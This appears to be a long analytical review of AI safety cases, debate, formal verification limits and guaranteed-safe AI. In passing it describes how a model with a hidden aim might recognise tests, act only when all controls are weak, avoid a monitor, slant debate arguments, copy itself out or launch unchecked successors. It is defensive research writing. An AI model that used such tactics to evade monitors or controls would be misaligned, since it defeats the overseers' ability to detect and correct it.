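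Correct answers can be harmful too. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed mathematically that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments to pursue another aim. In the older protocol they analysed, a slight slant in each round did not change the verdict, but over successive rounds it could convey more and more information about a matter the judge had not asked about. Checking for a persistent slant reduced the problem but made more work for the judge. A research agent could similarly write a series of accurate papers that steer a company away from a useful line of safety research.

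The sketch does not apply where a single action could cause a catastrophe, because retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues expect that a single action by the most dangerous superhuman systems could do this. They suggest having such a system propose many actions and using debate to assess them before it takes one, but they think this would only partly solve the problem.

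## The York proposals: judging AI safety cases by the standards of safety engineering

The cyber template and the debate sketch both follow a general approach that AI researchers set out in 2024 and 2025, borrowing the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. Safety engineers at the University of York think these researchers adopted the name and diagrams of safety cases but too little of the engineering behind them.

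### The 2024 and 2025 proposals

The 2024 proposal by Buhl and colleagues shows that the scope of a safety case can limit how long it stays valid. They sketch a case for a hypothetical trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use. The case leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolding. If improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

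The argument can start from the capability thresholds in the developer's own safety framework. The developer has to show that the model stays below every threshold and, because the thresholds might be wrong, also explain why a model below them is safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues preferred safety cases to detailed rules because AI changes quickly and developers know more about it than regulators do. They also thought the few companies involved had the resources for the extra work.

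*Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and support AI companies' safety commitments. The institute's summary, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes some everyday uses. Engineers could consult the case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing money from a bank. A response team could check whether the case already covers a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that somebody has posted on social media.

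### What AI researchers left out

Both proposals justify safety cases partly by their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history supports AI safety cases only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it. That is a fair point, although Ibrahim Habli, a co-author, had previously judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor.

Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers start the safety case too late. Engineers begin one when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing what happens when a bird hits a propeller is only one step among many. AI researchers, they write, mostly argue that a finished model is safe because the developer's tests found nothing wrong with it.

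This matters because some safeguards are available only early on. A developer can remove material about weapons from the data before training, but afterwards it has to stop the model from using what it has already learned.

The complaint is partly unfair, because Buhl and colleagues advised developers to sketch the argument during development, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and update it after release. The AI Security Institute's 2024 definition of a safety case also covered a "training or deployment context", and the debate sketch is largely about training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of this work discusses development, but they find it too brief on the subject.

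Under the York proposals, the argument should also start from hazards. The international guide they use defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, and reduce the risk from the rest. They track this work in a hazard log that supports the safety case.

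AI researchers often start from a level of damage instead. Clymer and colleagues, for example, define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. An engineer would log the goal as a hazard from the start, along with any minor harm it had caused. Minor incidents can be useful warnings, as the Nimrod's early fuel leaks should have been.

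Some of Feakins and colleagues' other objections are weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But a written argument against the developer's case is useful whatever it is called, for the reasons Leveson gave.

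Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about company culture. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. In their own view, a careful organisation matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. The Nimrod example supports this view, since people in three organisations overlooked errors that a visit to the aircraft would have exposed.

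### From a weapons hazard to a claim

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their method with two dangers. One is that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They reduce this risk in steps:

1. The model can help because its training data include relevant information. The data are too extensive for the developer to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, though imperfectly.
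3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer uses deliberative alignment, which trains the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers.
4. The "risk owner", the person or body responsible, decides whether to accept what is left. In the example, the owner accepts that training on ratings may make the model more inclined to flatter users.

The last step is odd because it deals with flattery, a side effect of one of the safeguards. The example leaves out how likely the model still is to help with a weapon, which the owner also needs to know.

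The published version of the paper turns this reasoning into a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. Below this goal, the diagram lists hazardous events and marks where the developer must justify confidence that the list is complete. The claim about weapons is that the developer has "sufficiently controlled" the capability. Controls during development, at deployment and afterwards support this claim. They include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking users' identities and monitoring the model's answers.

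This is an improvement on a single set of tests, because a reviewer can see which controls remain if one fails. But the diagram leaves the results blank, as in "X%", and gives no value of X that would be sufficient. Some results are also relative. If filtering makes harmful answers 90 per cent less frequent than in the previous model, but the new model receives ten times as many dangerous requests, it will give as many harmful answers as before.

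### When the hazard is a hidden aim

The other danger is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but has different ones. The diagram leaves the developer to choose between two definitions. Its suggested evidence includes signs that debate training made the model's stated reasoning more faithful, studies of whether the model internally recognises when it is being tested, and monitoring by another model. Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which deliberative alignment reduced the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

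The York proposals list deceptive alignment as a hazardous event, but under their own definitions it is a hazard. An analyst can work backwards from an event such as "the agent copies itself to an outside server" to an open network connection or a stolen password. It is much harder to work backwards from "the model has a hidden aim", because nobody can reliably say which training decisions would produce or prevent one.

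Estimating the probability is harder still. Suppose an honest model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests. A model with a hidden aim might do the same if it recognises most tests, so the result would not distinguish the two models. A fall from 10 to 1 per cent could mean that the model schemes less or that it has become better at recognising tests. Studying the model's internal workings might show which is true, which is a good reason to include such studies in the diagram. However, Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that even developers did not understand their models well enough for this.

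A model with a hidden aim can also defeat several controls at once. If three independent controls each miss one attempt in ten, all three will miss the same attempt only once in 1,000. But if the model can detect when all three are weak and acts only then, they may all miss the same attempts, and the combined miss rate could be as high as one in ten.

Hazard analysis can limit what a model with a hidden aim could do, even though it can't show that the model has no such aim. The analyst assumes that the aim exists, lists the harmful events it could lead to, and removes the model's means of causing each one. The company with the office agent did this when it took away the delete command, which worked whatever the agent's motives. The developer is then making a control argument instead of a trustworthiness argument. A control argument becomes harder to make as the agent gains autonomy, because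 the agent can reach more systems and combine actions in ways the analyst did not foresee.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation requires operators to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Buhl and colleagues describe how other industries commonly combine ALARP with two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, a risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction, and ALARP applies in between.

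Suppose a safeguard would halve a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. It would save 0.05 lives a year on average. If the regulator values each life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard if it cost £150,000 a year, but ALARP would probably require it, because that cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

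Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. Multiplying any probability by infinity gives infinity, so a risk of one in ten and a risk of one in a billion would look equally bad. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of reducing it, and no cost would be disproportionate.

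Using a finite number of deaths avoids the infinity. A one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance that eight billion people die would save eight lives on average. But nobody can measure so small a change in the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

ALARP has another weakness for advanced AI because it requires developers to do only what is practicable. If no known technique removes hidden aims, a developer could do everything practicable and still impose a very large risk. The upper limit on tolerable risk then matters more than ALARP. Feakins and colleagues leave it to regulators, users and developers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

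### The BIG argument

Habli was also the lead author of a more ambitious proposal. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, set out a structure for the whole safety case of a product that uses AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy, connects technical claims to the people and organisations involved, and builds on established safety practice. It has four layers:

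- The ethics argument is about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. One of its claims is that no group bears risk without any benefit.
- The system argument covers the whole product in its setting, including staff, backup equipment and monitoring. It has to show that the system stays safe even outside the conditions its designers planned for.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model shows that a model trained for one job meets the safety requirements that the system places on it.
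- The argument for a general-purpose model deals with capabilities that would be worrying in any product, such as helping to make weapons or hiding behaviour during tests.

One of their examples is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug used in treating it, can seriously harm the patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers therefore added a penalty to its training:

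*λ* × max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0),

where *V* is the change in dose from the previous step, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows with larger ones. They also gave the model information about relative changes in dose. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8 per cent of cases.

A reviewer can trace this safeguard from a patient injury down to a term in an equation. They can also see that the model still makes large changes more than twice as often as clinicians do, which the system argument would have to justify. Feakins and colleagues find this kind of tracing lacking in AI safety cases.

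The method worked because doctors already knew about the hazard and a computer could measure it. A developer has no comparable measure of a hidden aim. A developer who penalises only the deception that a monitor catches may train the model to avoid the monitor.

Such an aim would belong in the layer for general-purpose models, which is the least developed. Habli and colleagues redraw Clymer and colleagues' four kinds of argument in Goal Structuring Notation and require definitions of terms such as "unacceptable outcomes". They want developers to ensure with high confidence that models do not hide their behaviour during tests, but the structure gives developers no new way to gain that confidence. For this problem, the York framework depends on the same unfinished research as the proposals that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

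The York proposals' emphasis on context is more useful for assessing misuse risks. Habli and colleagues point out that a model with knowledge of biological weapons causes harm only if somebody wants to use that knowledge and has the necessary resources. Society can therefore also reduce the risk by controlling access to materials. An autonomous agent weakens this protection because it can carry out some of the steps that would otherwise need a person.

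### Building a case from templates

Lee, Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) and the University of Ottawa reviewed 112 studies for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They classified the claims, arguments and evidence they found, then designed templates that developers can combine.

Lee and colleagues distinguish between claims that a system cannot do something because of an outside control, such as a block on internet access, and claims that depend on the model itself, such as its tendency to refuse. If a separate filter makes the refusal, they count it as an outside control. The distinction is particularly relevant to hidden aims because a misaligned model could stop refusing whenever it chose, but it would have to get around the block on internet access.

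Lee and colleagues' review also gives the York proposals some outside support. At most a tenth of the studies connected safety claims to monitoring and management after release. Many included claims that a system was no worse than some baseline, but no information on how safe the baseline was. Lee and colleagues therefore require each completed template to include any comparison or threshold it uses, the standard its evidence must meet, and the changes that would require a new check.

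Templates make gaps easier to spot, but they can't ensure that an argument is good. One example is the argument that system X is safe because it is similar to system Y, which is safe. This is only as strong as the evidence that the two systems are alike in the ways that affect safety. Lee and colleagues expect a risk assessment to shape the claims, but a developer in a hurry could choose the claim it wants and then look for evidence to support it, which is the habit Leveson warned about.

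### Known failures and stable designs

Lee and colleagues also provide the best reply to the York proposals. They argue that established safety cases assume engineers know how a system can fail and that its design stays stable. AI developers, however, train a model on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, and discover many of its abilities afterwards. The model's behaviour also depends on the prompts and tools it receives, and a supplier may update it without telling the companies that use it.

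This weakens the comparison with aircraft. Aerospace engineers can often predict how a design decision will affect safety before they build anything, whereas AI developers usually have to train and test a model to learn the decision's effect. Their reliance on testing therefore partly reflects a lack of theory, and more care early in development would not fully replace testing. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer to AI, but they expect other parts of safety engineering to transfer.

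The reply is a stronger objection to hazard lists than to York's demand that developers maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. A list written before training will miss abilities that nobody predicted, but a developer has more reason to keep revising the case if the system keeps changing. The Nimrod's design changed too, and its fire risk came from modifications made over twenty years. An AI developer could reopen its hazard analysis whenever tests reveal a new ability or an agent receives a new tool. That would catch many changes, though not an aim that the model successfully hides.

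A reviewer using each approach would ask different questions about the same argument:

| Approach | Tests for the argument |
|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | Do the claims together show that the system meets its safety objective within a stated scope? Would they convince someone who presumes it is unsafe? |
| Feakins and colleagues | Does the argument start from hazards and cover every stage from design to retirement? Who has accepted the remaining risk? |
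| Habli and colleagues | Can a reviewer trace each technical requirement to a harm in a particular setting? Do the people who bear the risk also benefit? |
| Lee and colleagues | Does each claim state its threshold or comparison? What standard must the evidence meet, and which changes require a new check? |

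## Jilk's theorem: why no general procedure can verify every agent

None of the approaches described so far can show that an AI model has no hidden aim. That problem would be much less serious if a program could read any agent's code and determine whether the agent would ever break its rules. Jilk (2016) argued in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that nobody can write such a program. Jilk was responding to researchers who talked of "ensuring" or "proving" that a future general AI would be safe.

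### Good and bad histories

Jilk describes an agent as a system that works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *y* and then receives an observation *x*. A history is the complete record so far, *y*₁*x*₁*y*₂*x*₂…*y*ₙ*x*ₙ, and the agent's policy *P* determines its next action from the history. The specification is a set *G* of good histories, and all other histories are bad.

A simplified office agent has two actions, "wait" and "delete", and two possible observations, "approval" (a manager approves a deletion) and "nothing". Let *G* be the set of histories in which each deletion comes directly after an approval. The history "wait, approval, delete, nothing" is good, but "wait, nothing, delete, approval" is bad because the approval came after the deletion.

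An agent passes if it can never turn a good history into a bad one. This means that for every good history *h* and every observation *x* that might come next,

*h P*(*h*) *x* is in *G*.

An agent passes if it always waits or if it deletes only after an approval. It fails if it deletes in every hundredth cycle, whether or not the deletion was approved.

The theorem requires *G* to be non-trivial, meaning that some histories are good and some are bad. It also requires *G* to be viable, meaning that the empty history is good and that, for every good history and every possible next observation, some action keeps the history good. The office rule meets both conditions, since the agent may always wait. Jilk's theorem states that under these conditions no program can determine, for every policy, whether it passes.

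### Rice's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of a program's behaviour rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. A computer can easily check whether a program is longer than 100 lines, because that is a fact about its text. Whether the program will ever delete a record without approval is a fact about its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

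The theorem follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could tell, for every agent, whether it passes the office rule. Take any program *M* and build an agent that runs *M* and, once *M* stops, waits in every cycle. If *M* stops, the agent always waits, so it passes. If *M* runs for ever, the agent never produces an action, so it fails. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

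The argument also works with an agent that never freezes, which avoids the objection that a frozen agent should not fail because it deletes nothing. In cycle *n*, this agent runs *M* for only *n* steps. It deletes a record, approved or not, if *M* has stopped by then, and otherwise waits. The agent always produces an action, and it can break the rule only if *M* eventually stops. A checker that worked for every agent of this kind would also solve the halting problem.

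In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes an ordinary-looking program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle calls an open problem. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test of practical length.

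### A gap in Jilk's proof

To apply Rice's theorem, Jilk has to show that at least one policy passes and at least one fails. A failing policy is easy to construct. The construction starts with any bad history and removes cycles from the end until the remaining history is good. A policy that responds to this good history with the action from the cycle removed last can produce a bad history, so it fails.

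To construct a policy that passes, Jilk chooses, after each good history, an action that keeps the history good whatever the agent observes next. Jilk relies on viability to guarantee that such an action exists, but viability guarantees only that each possible observation has a suitable action, which may be different for each one. The agent has to act before it sees the observation, so it needs a single action that suits all of them.

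Suppose an agent has to call coin tosses, and *G* contains the histories in which every call matches the toss that follows. This *G* is non-trivial, and it is viable because "heads" would match heads and "tails" would match tails. Yet no policy passes, since the coin can always land the other way. The theorem as Jilk states it is therefore false, because a checker can correctly answer "fail" for every agent without looking at its code.

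Two more conditions repair it. The first is that the last observation in a history does not affect whether the history is good, so an action that is good for one next observation is good for all of them. Jilk defines this condition, consequence-independence, but does not use it in the theorem. The second is that *G* is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given history is good. A policy can then try each action in turn until it finds a good one. Without decidability, a good action might always exist without any program being able to find one every time, and the checker could again answer "fail" for every agent.

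The office rule meets both conditions, as do many other rules about actions. The theorem also holds for any non-trivial, viable *G* as long as at least one program passes.

The gap does little to help a developer who wants a guarantee about results. A rule that a trading agent must make a profit every day is much like the coin rule. Whichever way prices move, some trade would have been profitable, but the agent has to choose before they move, and not trading also breaks the rule. Verification is easy because no agent can be certain to comply.

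### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Jilk's theorem treats "pass" and "fail" alike, but one is often easier to establish than the other. Pérez-Acle asks whether a checker that may take as long as it likes could eventually confirm every program that breaks a rule, or every program that keeps it, without ever being wrong. The answers depend on the rule:

| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
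|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets you hold | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Call the audit tool when given a particular input | No | Yes |

A checker can confirm that a program opens the safe by running it until it does. But if the safe is still closed after a million steps, the program might open it on the next one. The last rule is the reverse, because one call to the audit tool shows that the program complies, whatever it does afterwards. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require something the program visibly does, where they can. This advice helps with a rule about audits, but most of the rules that matter for safety forbid something.

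### Proofs about particular agents

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every agent. It allows proofs about particular agents, as Jilk acknowledges, and an agent that never acts is an easy case. Yampolskiy doubts that people can control advanced AI, but in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he accepts that an engineer can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses from its source code. Current attempts to prove things about AI systems depend on this possibility of verifying particular agents.

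Jilk objects to the work such proofs require. Developers would have to prove the claim again whenever they changed the code, and they change the code of an experimental system constantly. This objection was reasonable in 2016 but is weaker now that AI systems can write long computer-checked proofs. The harder problem is stating precisely what the proof should show.

For any given proof system, there are safe programs that the system cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a proof of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no such proof exists, because the program would find it, open the safe and so be unsafe. The program therefore searches forever and is safe, but the system cannot prove it. A person who trusts the system can see that the program is safe, but only by reasoning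 from outside the system.

Such programs may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs and found that about 1.6 per cent of those that could be classified were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test missed none of any length. The difficult cases were programs designed to defeat the checker. These results are reassuring about accidental faults, but less so about a misaligned agent, which might have learned to delay bad behaviour until after a test.

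### The Kolmogorov complexity result

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a stronger limit that would apply even to checking a single decision. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list of results can output them.

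Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string *x*, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should follow. *P*(*x*) now stands for the statement that the output complies. The theorem is that, for any sound proof system and any large enough *n*, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

To see why, suppose that it could. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the *x* in that statement. This program needs a fixed number of bits, plus roughly log *n* bits to specify *n*, which is far fewer than *n* when *n* is large. But the statement implies that no program that short can print *x*, which is a contradiction.

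The theorem is correct, but its proof does not depend on compliance. The system cannot prove that *x* is complex, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. This does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. If the policy is that a car must stop at least two metres behind the vehicle in front, a verifier can check the distance in the record without proving that the record is complex, however random the rest of it is.

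Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This may be a good idea, but the theorem does not support it, because if a compliant output really had no proof, the system could not attach one.

### Agents that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reply to such undecidability results in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no general procedure can verify every AI system, but argue that developers can choose to build systems that are easier to verify. A developer would start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

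This works well for some properties. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes. A final step can also keep every output between 0 and 1. However, Melo and colleagues do not identify parts and combinations that would preserve honesty or any other complex behaviour people want from a language model.

Melo and colleagues also propose that AI systems should always stop. If a system accepts inputs of *L* bits and always stops, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge each output, so the question is decidable. A 100-character email takes up 800 bits, which gives about 10²⁴¹ possible emails. They acknowledge that such a check is impractical and suggest limiting systems to a more tractable number of inputs, such as 2⁸⁰, but a computer that checked a billion inputs per second would still need about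 38 million years.

The fixed input size is essential. If inputs can be of any length, no general procedure can check every program, even among programs that stop on every input. Given an input of length *n*, such a program could run *M* for *n* steps and misbehave if *M* had stopped by then.

Agents bring the original problem back, because they call a model again and again in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps, which would work if the agent cannot reset it. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function

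*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is a much weaker safeguard. The agent will stop only if it actually pursues this utility function, and whether a trained system pursues the aims its developers gave it is the very thing they are trying to verify.

Pérez-Acle shows why a time limit does not make checking fast. With a limit of *T* steps, a checker can always run the program for *T* steps and observe the result. But any checker that takes much less than *T* steps must sometimes be wrong or give no answer, because someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict.

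Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Checking a single finite system is possible in principle, but in the worst case it is so hard that no efficient method is likely to exist. Checking that a property holds for every possible finite system, of any size, is undecidable. The difficulty of checking a single system is a serious practical obstacle. The undecidability matters less, since a company only needs to verify the system it runs. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself might turn into any of the others, so how much the undecidability matters depends on how freely the developer lets the system change.

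The title of Melo and colleagues' paper is stronger than the claim in its text. They state that making a system halt allows one, in principle, to find out whether it is aligned, but does not make it aligned.

### A filter on actions

The office company's proof covered the agent's database permissions but not the AI model. Jilk proposes a more general version of this approach, a "deontological governor" that examines each action before the agent takes it. If the action would keep the history good, the governor allows it. Otherwise, it substitutes one that would.

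A developer has to verify only the governor, which can be a small and simple program. The governor does not need to change when the agent learns or when the developer replaces the underlying model. The undecidability of the agent's behaviour no longer matters, because the governor evaluates each proposed action without having to predict what the agent will do.

Jilk is right that the governor needs a decidable *G*. But the claim that viability ensures there is always an acceptable substitute repeats the mistake in the theorem. Under the coin rule, neither call is certain to be good. A governor can enforce a rule only if, in every situation, at least one action is acceptable whatever happens next.

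Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out the limits for agents that use software tools. A filter that acts before each action can enforce a rule if every violation happens at an identifiable moment and the filter has the information to recognise it. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments:

- A daily limit on payments to each recipient is enforceable, because the filter can keep a running total.
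- A ban on emailing personal information to people outside an approved list is harder, because something has to judge whether the text contains personal information, and that judge will make mistakes.
- A requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation is not enforceable in this way. Once the payment has gone through, the filter cannot take it back or make the agent send the confirmation.

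Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a working filter of this kind in *LEANGUARD*. A computer-checked proof covers the actions the filter lets through, but not the model's reasoning.

A filter can stop only the actions that pass through it. Jilk notes that the rules must forbid the agent from tampering with the governor, and that a change to the agent's sensors or controls requires new rules. More autonomous agents usually have more tools, and each tool adds actions that the developer must classify as good or bad.

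### Learning and successors

Jilk also argues that a proof about an agent that learns has to cover everything it might learn. The theorem adds little to this argument, because a policy in Jilk's formalism may depend on the whole history, so a learning agent is just another policy. The practical difficulty remains, because 100 cycles with two possible observations per cycle allow about 10³⁰ sequences of observations. A proof can sometimes cover them all at once, as the proof about the office agent's permissions did, but only if the reason for good behaviour does not depend on what the agent has learned. Tests cannot do this, because they examine the agent only as it was when tested.

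A different problem arises when an agent can write and launch a successor. If the successor breaks the rules, the first agent has caused the harm indirectly, so *G* should allow only good successors. But that rule is undecidable, because to enforce it the governor would have to determine whether an arbitrary program will always behave well, which no program can do.

This is the only one of Jilk's arguments about autonomy that depends on undecidability, and a developer can avoid it with a stricter rule. The governor could block all successors, or allow only those that come with a proof it can check. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, but warns that successors would then need the same inputs and outputs, and that the governor might be unable to verify that the agent had installed it correctly. All these rules would exclude some successors that would have behaved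 well, which developers may be reluctant to accept if they want AI systems to improve themselves.

Gumbau Mezquita tries to prove the stronger claim that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after it next changes itself. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting guarantees. The proof has a gap similar to Jilk's. It shows that the question is undecidable across all systems, safe and unsafe, but leaves open whether it is decidable for the safe ones. In the paper's example, a system counts as safe if it answers every input, and the change leaves it able to answer at most one. Every safe system therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for all of them.

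The conclusion holds for a system that can replace itself with any program, because the replacement is then an arbitrary program, but it does not hold for every system that changes. For example, the sales company could replace the office agent's model every week, and the agent's account would still have no delete command.

### Consequences and intentions

Jilk's argument about consequences does not depend on the theorem. People care about what happens in the world, but *G* contains only sequences of actions and observations. To choose the right *G*, a developer must know which movements of a robot arm, or which words in an email, will lead to harm. That requires a model of physics and human behaviour, and no such model is complete. This problem of validation would remain even if someone found a perfect way to verify agents.

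A developer who wants an agent to follow the rule "never kill a human" could list weapons, poisons and other forbidden methods. The list would never be complete, and an agent that stood to gain from a death could look for a method that was not on it. The developer could instead forbid the agent from causing a death, but someone would then have to define "cause" and decide, for example, how much added risk to a stranger counts.

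Jilk concludes that absolute guarantees of good outcomes are impossible and that people should stop using the language of certainty about general AI. For agents that act in an open world, the argument about consequences supports this conclusion better than the theorem does, because the theorem still allows proofs about particular agents. But the argument rules out only certainty, so the paper's abstract goes too far in calling attempts at validation "futile". Waymo cannot predict every consequence of a software release, yet its crash record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

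The last argument concerns intentions. Some researchers make verification easier by dividing an agent into layers and verifying only the one that makes decisions. Jilk uses an extreme example to show how this can fail. An agent contains a component that outputs "Good" or "Bad" to indicate whether the agent has chosen a good action. Its developers build the component so that it always outputs "Good", and they can easily prove that it does. The agent then has provably good intentions, but the proof doesn't show that it will behave well, because its behaviour depends on everything outside that component.

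Real layered designs are better than this, since the verified decisions do affect what the agent does. But other parts of the agent still have to interpret what the sensors detect and turn decisions into movements. Suppose engineers prove that a car's planning software never chooses to drive into a pedestrian. If the camera system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the car may hit them even though the proof is correct.

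This argument also doesn't depend on a theorem, and it applies to research on hidden aims. If researchers proved that a model had no aim its developers would reject, the proof would cover only the model's intentions. The model could still delete the wrong records because it misunderstood a request.

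## Guaranteed safe AI: what a proof about an AI system covers

Jilk's theorem rules out a general procedure for verifying every agent, but engineers can still prove properties of particular programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) produced one of the largest such proofs, for a microkernel called seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory that every other program uses, so a mistake in it can expose everything else on the machine. The computer-checked proof establishes seL4's functional correctness, which means that the code always follows an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave.

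The proof rules out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Testers could search for such errors for years without knowing whether any remained. Researchers later extended the proof to the binary code for some types of processor. They also proved that, under the kernel's rules, programs cannot read or change data without permission.

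Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 8,700 lines of C code, of which it verified 7,500. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or nearly 27 lines for each verified line of code.

The proof also has premises, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, written directly in the processor's instructions, are correct.
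- Another 1,200 lines start the kernel properly.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Other devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof about reading data, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The developers know that the last premise is false, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still true, but it covers only the channels in the model. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on the timing problem.

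A short list of premises is much easier to review than thousands of lines of code. But someone has to check the physical premises by observation, and a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can still make a proven kernel malfunction. The specification also needs checking because, as the seL4 developers warn, proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

The guarantee has nonetheless proved useful outside the laboratory. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, red teams attacked real systems, including a crewed helicopter, that were built with seL4 and other verified software. The verified parts withstood the attacks, according to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme that she directs.

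### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The seL4 specification describes only what happens inside a computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees about how AI systems affect the world outside it. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation. The world model is meant to close the gap that Jilk identified between an agent's actions and their consequences.

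Nobody needs to understand how the AI system works, as long as the verifier can check it or its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach may be easier than making the system understandable, because a model of a problem can be much simpler than a good solution. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

### From specification to certificate

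Suppose a water company wants a neural network to control the valve that fills a tank 10 metres deep. The specification is that the water level, *h*, never exceeds 10 metres.

The company's engineers write a simple world model. Each minute, the network chooses an inflow *v* that would raise the level by between 0 and 0.5 metres. The valve closes slowly, so *v* can fall by at most 0.1 from one minute to the next. Customers then draw off an amount *d*, which lowers the level by between 0 and 0.3 metres. If *h*′ and *v*′ are the next minute's level and inflow,

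*h*′ = *h* + *v*′ − *d*.

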